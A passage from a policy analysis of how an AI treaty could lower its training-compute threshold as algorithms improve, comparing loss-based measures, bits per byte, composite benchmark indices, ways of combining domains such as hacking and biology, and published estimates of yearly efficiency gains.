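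An indexed compute threshold handles both problems better than a limit on loss. Operations spent on reinforcement learning count towards the total, so developers can't avoid the limit by moving effort there. The threshold also falls when better methods appear, but this only works if performance on the reference task reflects gains from later training.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token then carries less information and is easier to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this is not hard.

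Take a text of 1,000 bytes, a byte being the unit in which computers store characters. One model cuts it into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80. Another cuts it into 400 tokens and has an average loss of 0.50. A limit of 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second. But the total loss is 250 × 0.80 = 200 for the first and 400 × 0.50 = 200 for the second, so they predict the text equally well. The fair comparison divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

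bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models score 200 / (1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.29 bits per byte. The factor ln 2 only converts natural logarithms into bits.

The same difficulty may affect OpenAI's own curve. The company switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses do not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and an uncorrected curve would understate progress.

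Small errors of this kind would matter a lot in a treaty because loss falls slowly as compute rises. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, reducing the portion of the loss above its floor by 1% takes about 11% more compute. A 5% mistake in converting between tokenizers would therefore shift the efficiency index by roughly 70%.

Bits per byte only makes two models comparable if both sides measure it on the same text. OpenAI's private code would not be suitable, because China's experts could not inspect it and OpenAI could train on it. The parties would need a common text with fixed proportions of English and Chinese. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so changing the mix would change the score.

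Keeping the text out of training data for many years is harder. The panel could collect new text each year, written after every model under test had finished training, and run the preserved first-day model on it alongside the new one. But the new model would know more about recent events and vocabulary, and this would appear in the index as greater efficiency. It would be better to set aside a large body of unpublished text when the treaty begins, keep it sealed, and test models on it only on machines that the panel controls. The text could include private code, correspondence and records from both countries, though finding enough of it may be difficult. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its own held-out sample is small.

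Even a sealed text favours some kinds of training data over others. Models trained on more code will predict code better, but they may not be better at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's curve because recent models train on more code than older ones.

### How far capability rises at fixed perplexity

Ivanov tested Ord's objection and the larger question of how much progress is missed by measuring loss. He took 19 *open-weight* reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers.

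Ivanov then fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date, and it accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same perplexity, predicted scores rise by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

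The choice among the three collections of text made little difference, which is some evidence against Ord's worry about code. But the sample had only 19 models and excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's machine. Narrowing the sample, for example to one laboratory's models, changed the estimate more than the choice of text did, though the error bars always included 52%. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity left later training and run-time reasoning as the only ways to improve.

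If it did carry over, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The result suggests that a loss-based treaty index would leave out a large share of what makes new models better. That share could be well below half, because some of the 6.9 points may come from more compute spent on reinforcement learning or from longer reasoning, neither of which is a gain in training efficiency.

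### Single benchmarks

Benchmarks test the finished model, so they pick up gains from later training. Their best-known weakness is saturation. The newsletter Understanding AI describes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as a typical case. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the top model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

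Saturation would make a benchmark useless for limiting the strongest models, but it is a smaller problem for a treaty index. If the best training recipe on the treaty's first day scores 60% at the compute limit, the benchmark never has to measure performance above that level. A test that the leading models have saturated could therefore still work, provided that a model trained at the limit scores somewhere in the middle.

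Leakage is the bigger danger. A public benchmark that determined a legal threshold would be on the internet for decades, and developers already train for the skills that benchmarks test. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models do better on common benchmarks when the words in their training text resemble the words in the test. A developer could therefore raise a score by choosing training text with similar wording, even if it included no test questions.

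A single benchmark can also give an erratic estimate of compute. Some abilities appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in OpenAI's early GPT-3 models. If a score jumps from 20% to 80% over a small range of compute, the estimate depends heavily on where the parties set the target. A few lucky answers could also change the estimate by a factor of several if the score barely changes over a wide range of compute.

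### The composite score

The ECI softens these problems by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 88% on one with a slope of 2. A steep slope means that the benchmark's questions are all of similar difficulty.

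A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI rescales the results into numbers such as 127 or 149.

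The paper's error bars show how far one model's capability can move before the overall error of the fit grows by 5%. They indicate how tightly the data constrain a score, not the probability that the true value lies in the range. The published index does have confidence intervals. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The best ECI score has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, according to the Epoch AI figure that Ivanov cites, so this interval of nearly seven points covers about five months of progress.

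Equal increases in the ECI may also not represent equal improvements in capability. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. This is a strong objection to claims about how fast capability is growing, but it matters less for an efficiency index, which only needs to establish that two models have the same score.

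A treaty could not simply adopt the index that Epoch AI publishes, because Epoch AI keeps adding models and benchmarks, and each new fit can change the scores of old models. Some of the scores also come from outside sources that tested models in different ways. The parties would have to freeze the list of benchmarks, each benchmark's difficulty and slope, and the testing procedure. Epoch AI's code is public, so either side could repeat the calculation. A Chinese delegation might still object that Google DeepMind paid for the original study and employs two of its five authors. Anthropic's version would be harder to accept because, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, it includes internal benchmarks.

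### From limiting capability to comparing compute

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to measure capability directly and slow down when it reaches some level. Kaplan argues that total training compute has become a much poorer guide to capability than loss, because algorithms have improved so fast. 机器之心 quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. The efficiency index is meant to address this strong argument against a fixed compute threshold.

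For the index, the panel needs to know how performance changes with compute. The charts OpenAI and Anthropic published show loss by date, which mixes the effects of better methods and larger runs. Raschka said he would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The panel would have to make such a chart for each recipe by training models of several sizes up to the limit, then read off the compute at which each curve reaches the agreed score.

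| Measure | Stays fixed for years | Resists leakage | Separates models near the limit | Both sides can run it | Counts later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on one company's code | Yes | While the code stays private | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per byte on a sealed common text | Yes | While the seal holds | Yes | Yes | No |
| One public benchmark | Yes, but developers train for it | Poorly | If the parties choose a suitable one | Yes | Yes |
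| Frozen composite of benchmarks | If nobody adds or removes tests | Better if many tests are secret | Yes, with an error of several points | If both have access to every test | Yes |

Bits per byte on a sealed text comes closest to meeting the four requirements at the start of this section, but it misses gains from later training, which has produced much of the recent progress. A frozen composite is therefore the better choice for the legal index, even though it is less precise and harder to protect. The panel should also measure bits per byte, which takes little extra work once it has trained the models. If the composite shows a large gain and bits per byte shows none, either later training has improved or developers have learned to prepare models for the tests. The panel could then test the models on a reserve set of secret questions to find out which.

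The parties would also have to accept that a composite can give the same score to models with very different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. The index would show no gain if a new recipe matched the first-day recipe's composite score, even if the new recipe produced a model that was much better at programming or hacking.

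## Combining domains that improve at different speeds

If training methods improve faster in one domain than in the rest, an index that averages all domains falls further behind the fast one every year. Suppose that each year efficiency triples on general language tasks and rises tenfold in hacking. After three years, an index based on language tasks would lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Hacking methods would by then be 1,000 times as efficient, so a training run at the new limit would produce a model as capable at hacking as one trained with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP on the treaty's first day, which is 37 times what the parties meant to allow.

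Measured rates differ between fields. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the gain in training efficiency at tenfold every two to five years across image classification, game-playing and language, or 1.6 to 3.2 times a year. After three years, thresholds lowered at the slowest and fastest of these rates would differ by a factor of eight. But some of the difference in rates comes from how researchers measured each field.

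### Older rates from images, games and classical algorithms

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much training compute newer image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, on a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. The 44-fold figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. The model had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

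In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving time of nine months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or a yearly gain of 1.4 to 8 times. They also calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could change about tenfold depending on the accuracy level chosen. An old model can reach an easy level with a little more compute, but it might need an arbitrarily large amount to match the best current models.

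Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation, where compute needs fell 61-fold in three years. For reinforcement learning, *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found that efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. On simulated control tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when the program worked from images. Dorner's figures measure how much experience a program needs, not how many operations it performs. A method that reuses the same experience can look more efficient while using more compute, so a treaty index could not use these rates without adjustment.

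Classical algorithms, in which a programmer specifies every step, have a longer record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, review a comparison of optimisation software from about 2001 and 2020. Excluding hardware gains, programs became 9 times faster on one class of problem and 50 times faster on a harder class, or about 12% and 23% a year. On another benchmark for the harder class, covering an earlier period, speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. Hernandez and Brown point out that the head of a company selling such software designed that benchmark and analysed the results. His commercial interest may not explain the gap, because the periods and problems also differ, but the same concern would give rival states reason to argue over who picks the tasks.

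Some fields have no typical rate of improvement. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time programs save on 118 well-known computing problems if they may return slightly wrong answers. Between 85% and 90% of the problems showed no noticeable speed-up, several improved by more than 1,000% a year, and very few fell in between. The median problem therefore shows no progress, and the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on a handful of problems.

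### Mathematics, coding, hacking and biology since 2025

Recent studies cover domains that matter more to a treaty, but most measure something other than training compute. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human professional needs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this length was doubling about every 3 months in mathematics contests and every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. The doubling time for science questions and programming was between 2 and 6 months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, models were about two years behind but improving at a similar rate.

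UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The revision raised the estimated growth from 2.8 times to 5.9 times a year, and two newer models then exceeded the revised trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. All these figures include the effect of larger training runs, so they don't measure how fast efficiency alone grew, which was probably more slowly.

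Prices give another partial view. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score. For open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of about three a year, with similar trends in science questions and contest mathematics. For programming, the paper had only 21 data points and could not rule out zero progress. A forum post using different programming tests, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, implies a 64-fold fall each year, but it does not separate out the effects of hardware or competition.

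In the science questions, the level of difficulty mattered far more than the choice between science and mathematics. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Epoch AI found an even wider spread across six benchmarks, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The treaty index excludes run-time costs, but its results also depend on how difficult the targets are. If the technical panel fixed an easy target in biology and a hard one in programming, programming could appear to improve faster for that reason alone. The panel can avoid this by setting each domain's target at the score that the best first-day recipe reaches at the treaty limit.

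Biology offers a rare recent comparison in training compute. In *ProtModernBERT*, Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026) used 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train a protein model that roughly matches ProtBERT, a 2021 model that took 6.0 × 10^21. That is a tenfold saving in about five years, or 1.6 times a year. But ESM2, a 2022 model, often beats both and took an estimated 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain was therefore at least sixfold in the roughly one year between ProtBERT and ESM2, and there may have been none since. Two or three models are too few to give a rate for biology, and these runs were more than a hundred times smaller than the proposed limit.

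The evidence therefore does not show whether training efficiency increases tenfold a year in one dangerous domain while only doubling in another. Because it might, a treaty would need a rule for that case.

### Three domains, four thresholds

Suppose training efficiency doubles each year in one domain, triples in a second and rises tenfold in a third, and the threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP. The table combines these rates in four ways. Its last two columns show how much compute would have been needed on the first day to match the performance of a run at the new limit, as a multiple of the original limit.

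| Rule | Yearly gain | Index after three years | Threshold after three years | Run at the limit, fastest domain | Run at the limit, slowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 37 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 3.9 | 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 17 | 0.13 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 125 | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1,000 | 10^21 FLOP | 1 | 0.008 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 10. The median would be the same even if the fastest domain improved a thousandfold each year. Only the maximum keeps every domain from rising above its first-day level, but developers in the slowest domain end up with less than 1% of the capacity they started with. The maximum also produces the limit that is hardest to enforce, because small unmonitored clusters could reach it soonest.

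### Weights, chaining and new tasks

Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, since some prices rise while others fall. They usually track a basket of goods, weighting each good by how much people spend on it. The simplest index divides the basket's cost today by its cost in the first year.

To apply that method to compute, suppose the basket consists of three models, one for each domain, which all took the same compute on the first day. Three years later they take 1/8, 1/27 and 1/1,000 of it. The whole basket then takes 5.4% of its original compute, so the index is 18 and the threshold is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, higher than any in the table. The slowest domain now accounts for over three quarters of the remaining compute, and further progress in the fastest hardly changes the total. This is right for a cost-of-living index, because a household has to buy food however cheap phones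 become, but wrong for a treaty, because one dangerous ability may be enough to cause a disaster.

The parties also have to decide whether to compare each year directly with the first, or to *chain* the index by multiplying the yearly changes together. With an arithmetic mean, the two methods give different results. Chaining three average yearly gains of 5 gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, while averaging the domains' cumulative gains of 8, 27 and 1,000 gives 345. The geometric mean gives 60 with both methods.

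Chaining arithmetic means also makes measurement errors look like progress. Suppose efficiency doesn't change in either of two domains, but the panel overestimates it in one by a factor of two and corrects the mistake a year later. The yearly averages are (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, which multiply to 1.125, so the threshold falls by 11% although nothing has improved. The geometric means multiply to exactly 1, so a geometric mean is the better choice if the parties want an average.

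They can give each domain its own weight by raising its gain to a power, with the powers adding up to 1:

G = g1^w1 × g2^w2 × g3^w3

With a weight of 0.6 on the fastest domain and 0.2 on each of the others, G is 5.7 a year and the threshold after three years is 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the fastest domain to the slowest raises that threshold by 62%.

Fixed weights leave less to argue about each year, but they may become outdated as views of the risks change. If the parties update the weights, they can avoid a sudden jump in the index by chaining it, which means applying the new weights only to later gains. Suppose they start with equal weights and switch to the weights above after two years, when the index stands at 15.3. Recalculating from the beginning would raise the index to 32.5 and cut the threshold by about half without any improvement in methods. A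 chained index would stay at 15.3. But if the old weights understated a danger, chaining leaves that error in the threshold.

New tasks are harder to handle because models will acquire abilities that no first-day recipe could reach at the limit, so the panel will have no first-day compute figure for comparison. Price statisticians add a new product by recording its price alongside the old ones for a period, then counting its price changes after that. The panel could add new tasks the same way, but it would miss any efficiency gains made on a task before it entered the basket.

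Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency often improves most before anyone demonstrates a capability. They suggest that DQN, an early game-playing system, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. An index that added Go when AlphaGo appeared would count none of that saving. If a new ability is dangerous, the parties would do better to renegotiate the threshold than to wait for the index to lower it.

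### Separate thresholds and general models

Setting a separate threshold for each domain would avoid averaging their rates of progress. A protein model's limit would follow progress in biology, and a self-driving system's would follow progress in driving. This works for specialised models, but a general model learns many domains in a single training run.

The revoked American order had this problem because its lower limit for biological models applied only if the training data was "primarily" biological. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included protein databases. The lower limit probably didn't apply to Galactica, because most of its data was text. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could also be exempt, even if its data included all of the roughly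 seven billion known protein sequences.

Inspectors could instead count the compute a developer uses to train on biological data, whatever share of the run it makes up. A run of 10^24 FLOP that used a tenth of its compute on protein sequences would then count as 10^23 FLOP of biological training. This would close the gap for biology, but it would not work for hacking, because a model learns to hack partly from ordinary code and technical writing. A general run would have to stay under every domain's limit, so the lowest limit would apply. Separate thresholds would therefore give the same result as the maximum for general models.

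Danger also depends on the starting point, not only on speed. Let D_i be the first-day compute at which a model becomes dangerous in domain i, and E_i(t) the efficiency index for that domain. A threshold meant to prevent danger in every domain would be

T(t) = the lowest value of D_i / E_i(t)

Suppose the slow domain becomes dangerous at 10^24 FLOP and the fast one at 10^26. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2 each year in the slow domain and 10 in the fast one, the slow domain sets the limit for almost three years, and then the fast one does. If every D_i equals 10^24, the formula reduces to the maximum. Nobody knows the real values, so a single starting figure is easier to agree on, but the fastest domain is not always the most urgent.

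### Which rule each side would prefer

A developer of driving software would want separate thresholds, because under the maximum, progress in hacking would lower its limit a thousandfold. A state that hoped to catch up in commercial AI would probably prefer the median. A state that already had strong models could accept the maximum more easily, since the MIRI draft would let it keep using them. Its rival might suspect that it was cautious for this reason. Governments mainly worried about catastrophe would also favour the maximum, at least among dangerous domains.

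Each state would have reason to press for heavy danger weights in domains where its rival was ahead and light ones where it led. A state that asked for a heavy weight on attacks against power grids might also reveal how vulnerable its own grid was. Since a small change in weights moves the threshold so much, the negotiations could be long.

Basing the threshold on the fastest-improving dangerous domain is easier to defend for general models. The parties would agree on a short list of dangerous domains, perhaps hacking, biology and AI research, and compute an index for each alongside the composite score. The index that had risen furthest would determine the threshold. Specialised models for domains outside the list could have their own, looser limits.

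The panel would need to test the best recipe for each domain, because one developer may not lead in all of them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Claude models had earlier shown the reverse pattern. These scores compare models with one another, so they do not show which domain is improving faster.

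The panel should also multiply together each domain's yearly improvements before taking the maximum across domains. If hacking improves tenfold in one year and twofold in the next, and biology does the opposite, each has improved twentyfold. Multiplying the two yearly maxima would instead give 100, which would set the threshold five times too low. Even when each domain is calculated separately, the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If three domains all improve threefold in a year, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the highest of the three will tend to be around 4.2. This bias grows with the number of domains, which is a good reason to keep the list of dangerous domains short.

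## Estimating the rate: methods, published figures and why they disagree

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. After three years at the higher rate, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, an amount of computation that sixteen H100s could perform in about five minutes.

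Algorithmic efficiency is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually estimate how much extra compute should have improved models and credit the rest of the improvement to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues liken this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. If researchers overestimate the effect of compute, they will underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

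### Fitting one equation to many models

The usual reference is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and could use about 231 of them. For each model they needed the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on one of three standard text collections. They then fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss:

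L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y0))

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication year and Y0 a reference year. The first term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from its limited training text. Both terms shrink as the years pass, so a later model performs as if it were larger and had read more. Parameter efficiency grows at the rate a/α a year and data efficiency at b/β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

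halving time = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

At a combined rate of 0.99 a year, efficiency doubles every 0.693 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months, and grows by a factor of e^0.99, or 2.7, each year.

The researchers tried around 90 variants of the equation, checking how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant accounts for about 91% of the variation in those models' performance. But the equation assumes a constant rate of progress, and the researchers warn that it is not very informative about short periods, which a yearly index would have to measure. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The well-known 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the average rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, and the data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

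### Two versions, two intervals

The abstract of the study's preprint gives a halving time of about 8 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the conference version gives the same halving time but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is wider even though a lower confidence level should make it narrower.

The two intervals cover different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's interval comes from the preferred equation alone, which gave 8.4 months with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. It shows how precisely the data determine the rate if that equation is right. The conference abstract's range matches the pooled results of many equations, which have a median of 7.5 months and run from 1.7 to 22.5, so it also includes uncertainty about which equation to use. The body of the conference paper calls this a 95% interval,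 so either that label or the abstract's is probably a mistake.

The preferred equation's result also changed between versions, to 6.1 months with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The preprint already included an estimate pooled from its ten best equations, of 7.8 months with a range of 1.5 to 17.6, but the first abstract left out this uncertainty about the equation.

The choice of interval would matter greatly in a negotiation. Halving times of 14 to 5 months give an efficiency index of 6 to 147 after three years, while the wider interval of 22 to 2 months gives 3 to about 260,000. The researchers doubt the fastest rates in their intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, which is close to the preprint's narrower range.

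### Selection bias

A different criticism comes from Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation treats all developers in a given year as equally good. In reality some have better methods than others, and a developer's methods may influence how much data and compute it decides to use. Whitfill simplifies the equation to the term for training text and adds each developer's hidden advantage, ε:

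ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y0) − βε

If developers with better methods also tend to use more text, the fitted β includes some of the effect of their methods and comes out too high. The estimated rate of progress, b/β, is then too low. The estimate is too high if these developers instead use less text because they can beat their competitors without using more.

Whitfill tested this with simulated models, using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when hidden skill and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ in skill, which Whitfill had to assume.

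Developers may differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across developers raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 in total, while the compute developers need to reach the same capability varies by a factor of up to 61.

The bias may make Ho and colleagues' rate too high. In experiments that hold the training method fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Whitfill calculates, as a first guess, that their rate could be nine times too high. Dividing the continuous growth rate by nine would cut the yearly gain from 2.7 times to about 1.1 times. That correction is probably too severe, because the retraining experiments described below show faster progress even in small models. Whitfill also notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons,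 and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

Whitfill prefers to address this problem with an experiment that assigns compute and methods to models independently of each other, as a technical panel would in its own training runs.

### Estimating efficiency from capability scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its composite capability scores instead of loss, so its estimate of efficiency includes later training. Its equation is

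C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b shows how good the training method is. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To find k, the researchers needed models that shared a training recipe but used different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among non-distilled models that set capability records. This gives an estimated annual efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about a factor of 6.

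The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mainly because the three families give different values of k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4 times, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of 20 times. When k is smaller, compute explains less of the rise in capability, so the method attributes more of it to better training. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

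They also ran the calculation on the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones. This gave a gain of 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This version is closer to what a treaty needs, because the index should follow the best available recipe, and the most capable model may have set its record because of a huge budget.

The method is sensitive to small errors in the capability scores. On the paper's scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, an error of 0.1 in a recipe's score changes its estimated efficiency by a factor of 1.8.

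### Finding the least compute that reaches a score

A more direct approach is to choose a score and record the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for models released from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, the author drew a line through the successive low-compute records and measured how steeply it fell.

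Compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of how informative each level was gave a factor of 57, which the title rounds to 60. But the factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 a year.

One critic blamed the result on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used vast amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next efficient model looks like a breakthrough. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that they were not responsible for the result.

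The critic's broader doubt about the method is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 with a similar score and a far lower compute estimate, but nobody thinks training methods improved tenfold in that week. Errors in the compute estimates also don't average out, because an underestimate may create a false record while an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis put the rate at about 200 times a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

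Some evidence suggests that catch-up is much faster than a factor of 3 a year. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a factor of about 40 a year. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* traces the least compute used to reach each score and finds a median factor of about 10 a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400. The paper describes this method as less reliable than its main one.

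The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. The author predicted that by September 2026 someone would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to match the score of a model that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of about 13 times, so the two disagreed more about method than about the likely rate.

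All these figures measure catch-up progress, so they are too high to use for the ban. They also measure the newer models at their highest reasoning effort, which replaces some training compute with run-time compute.

### Working back from the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate efficiency from the growth of METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which gives

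growth in efficiency = (growth in horizon / s) − growth in compute

where s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of about 1.19 a year. The researchers put s at 0.454, and dividing 1.19 by 0.454 gives a rate of about 2.62 for compute and efficiency combined. If compute grows 3.9 times a year, a continuous rate of about 1.35, that leaves about 1.27 for efficiency, or a gain of about 3.5 times a year. Their published estimate is also 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37.

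The interval is wide partly because a small change in s has a large effect on the estimated gain. Lowering s to 0.40 in the example raises the annual gain from 3.5 times to 5 times. The researchers could estimate s from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and they inferred many of the time horizons from ordinary benchmark scores.

The result also depends on the years covered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites evidence that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024. Using four months in the example, with everything else unchanged, gives a rate of 25 times a year. Some of that acceleration came from models that reason for longer before answering, so not all of it should be attributed to better training.

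### Prices and the cost of running a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. *The Price of Progress* bases its figure of about 3 times a year on open-weight models. Many companies can offer the same one, which limits the effect of any one company's profit margin on the price. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), hardware performance for the price improved by about 1.3 times a year, and algorithms accounted for a further 3.22 times on a test of graduate-level science questions. Multiplying the two gives a fall in cost of about 4.2 times a year.

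Even with the hardware gain removed, this measures how efficiently models run, not how efficiently developers train them. Suppose a developer halves a model's size and makes up for the lost performance by training on three times as much text. Each answer then takes half as much computation, but training takes 50% more, because training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text.

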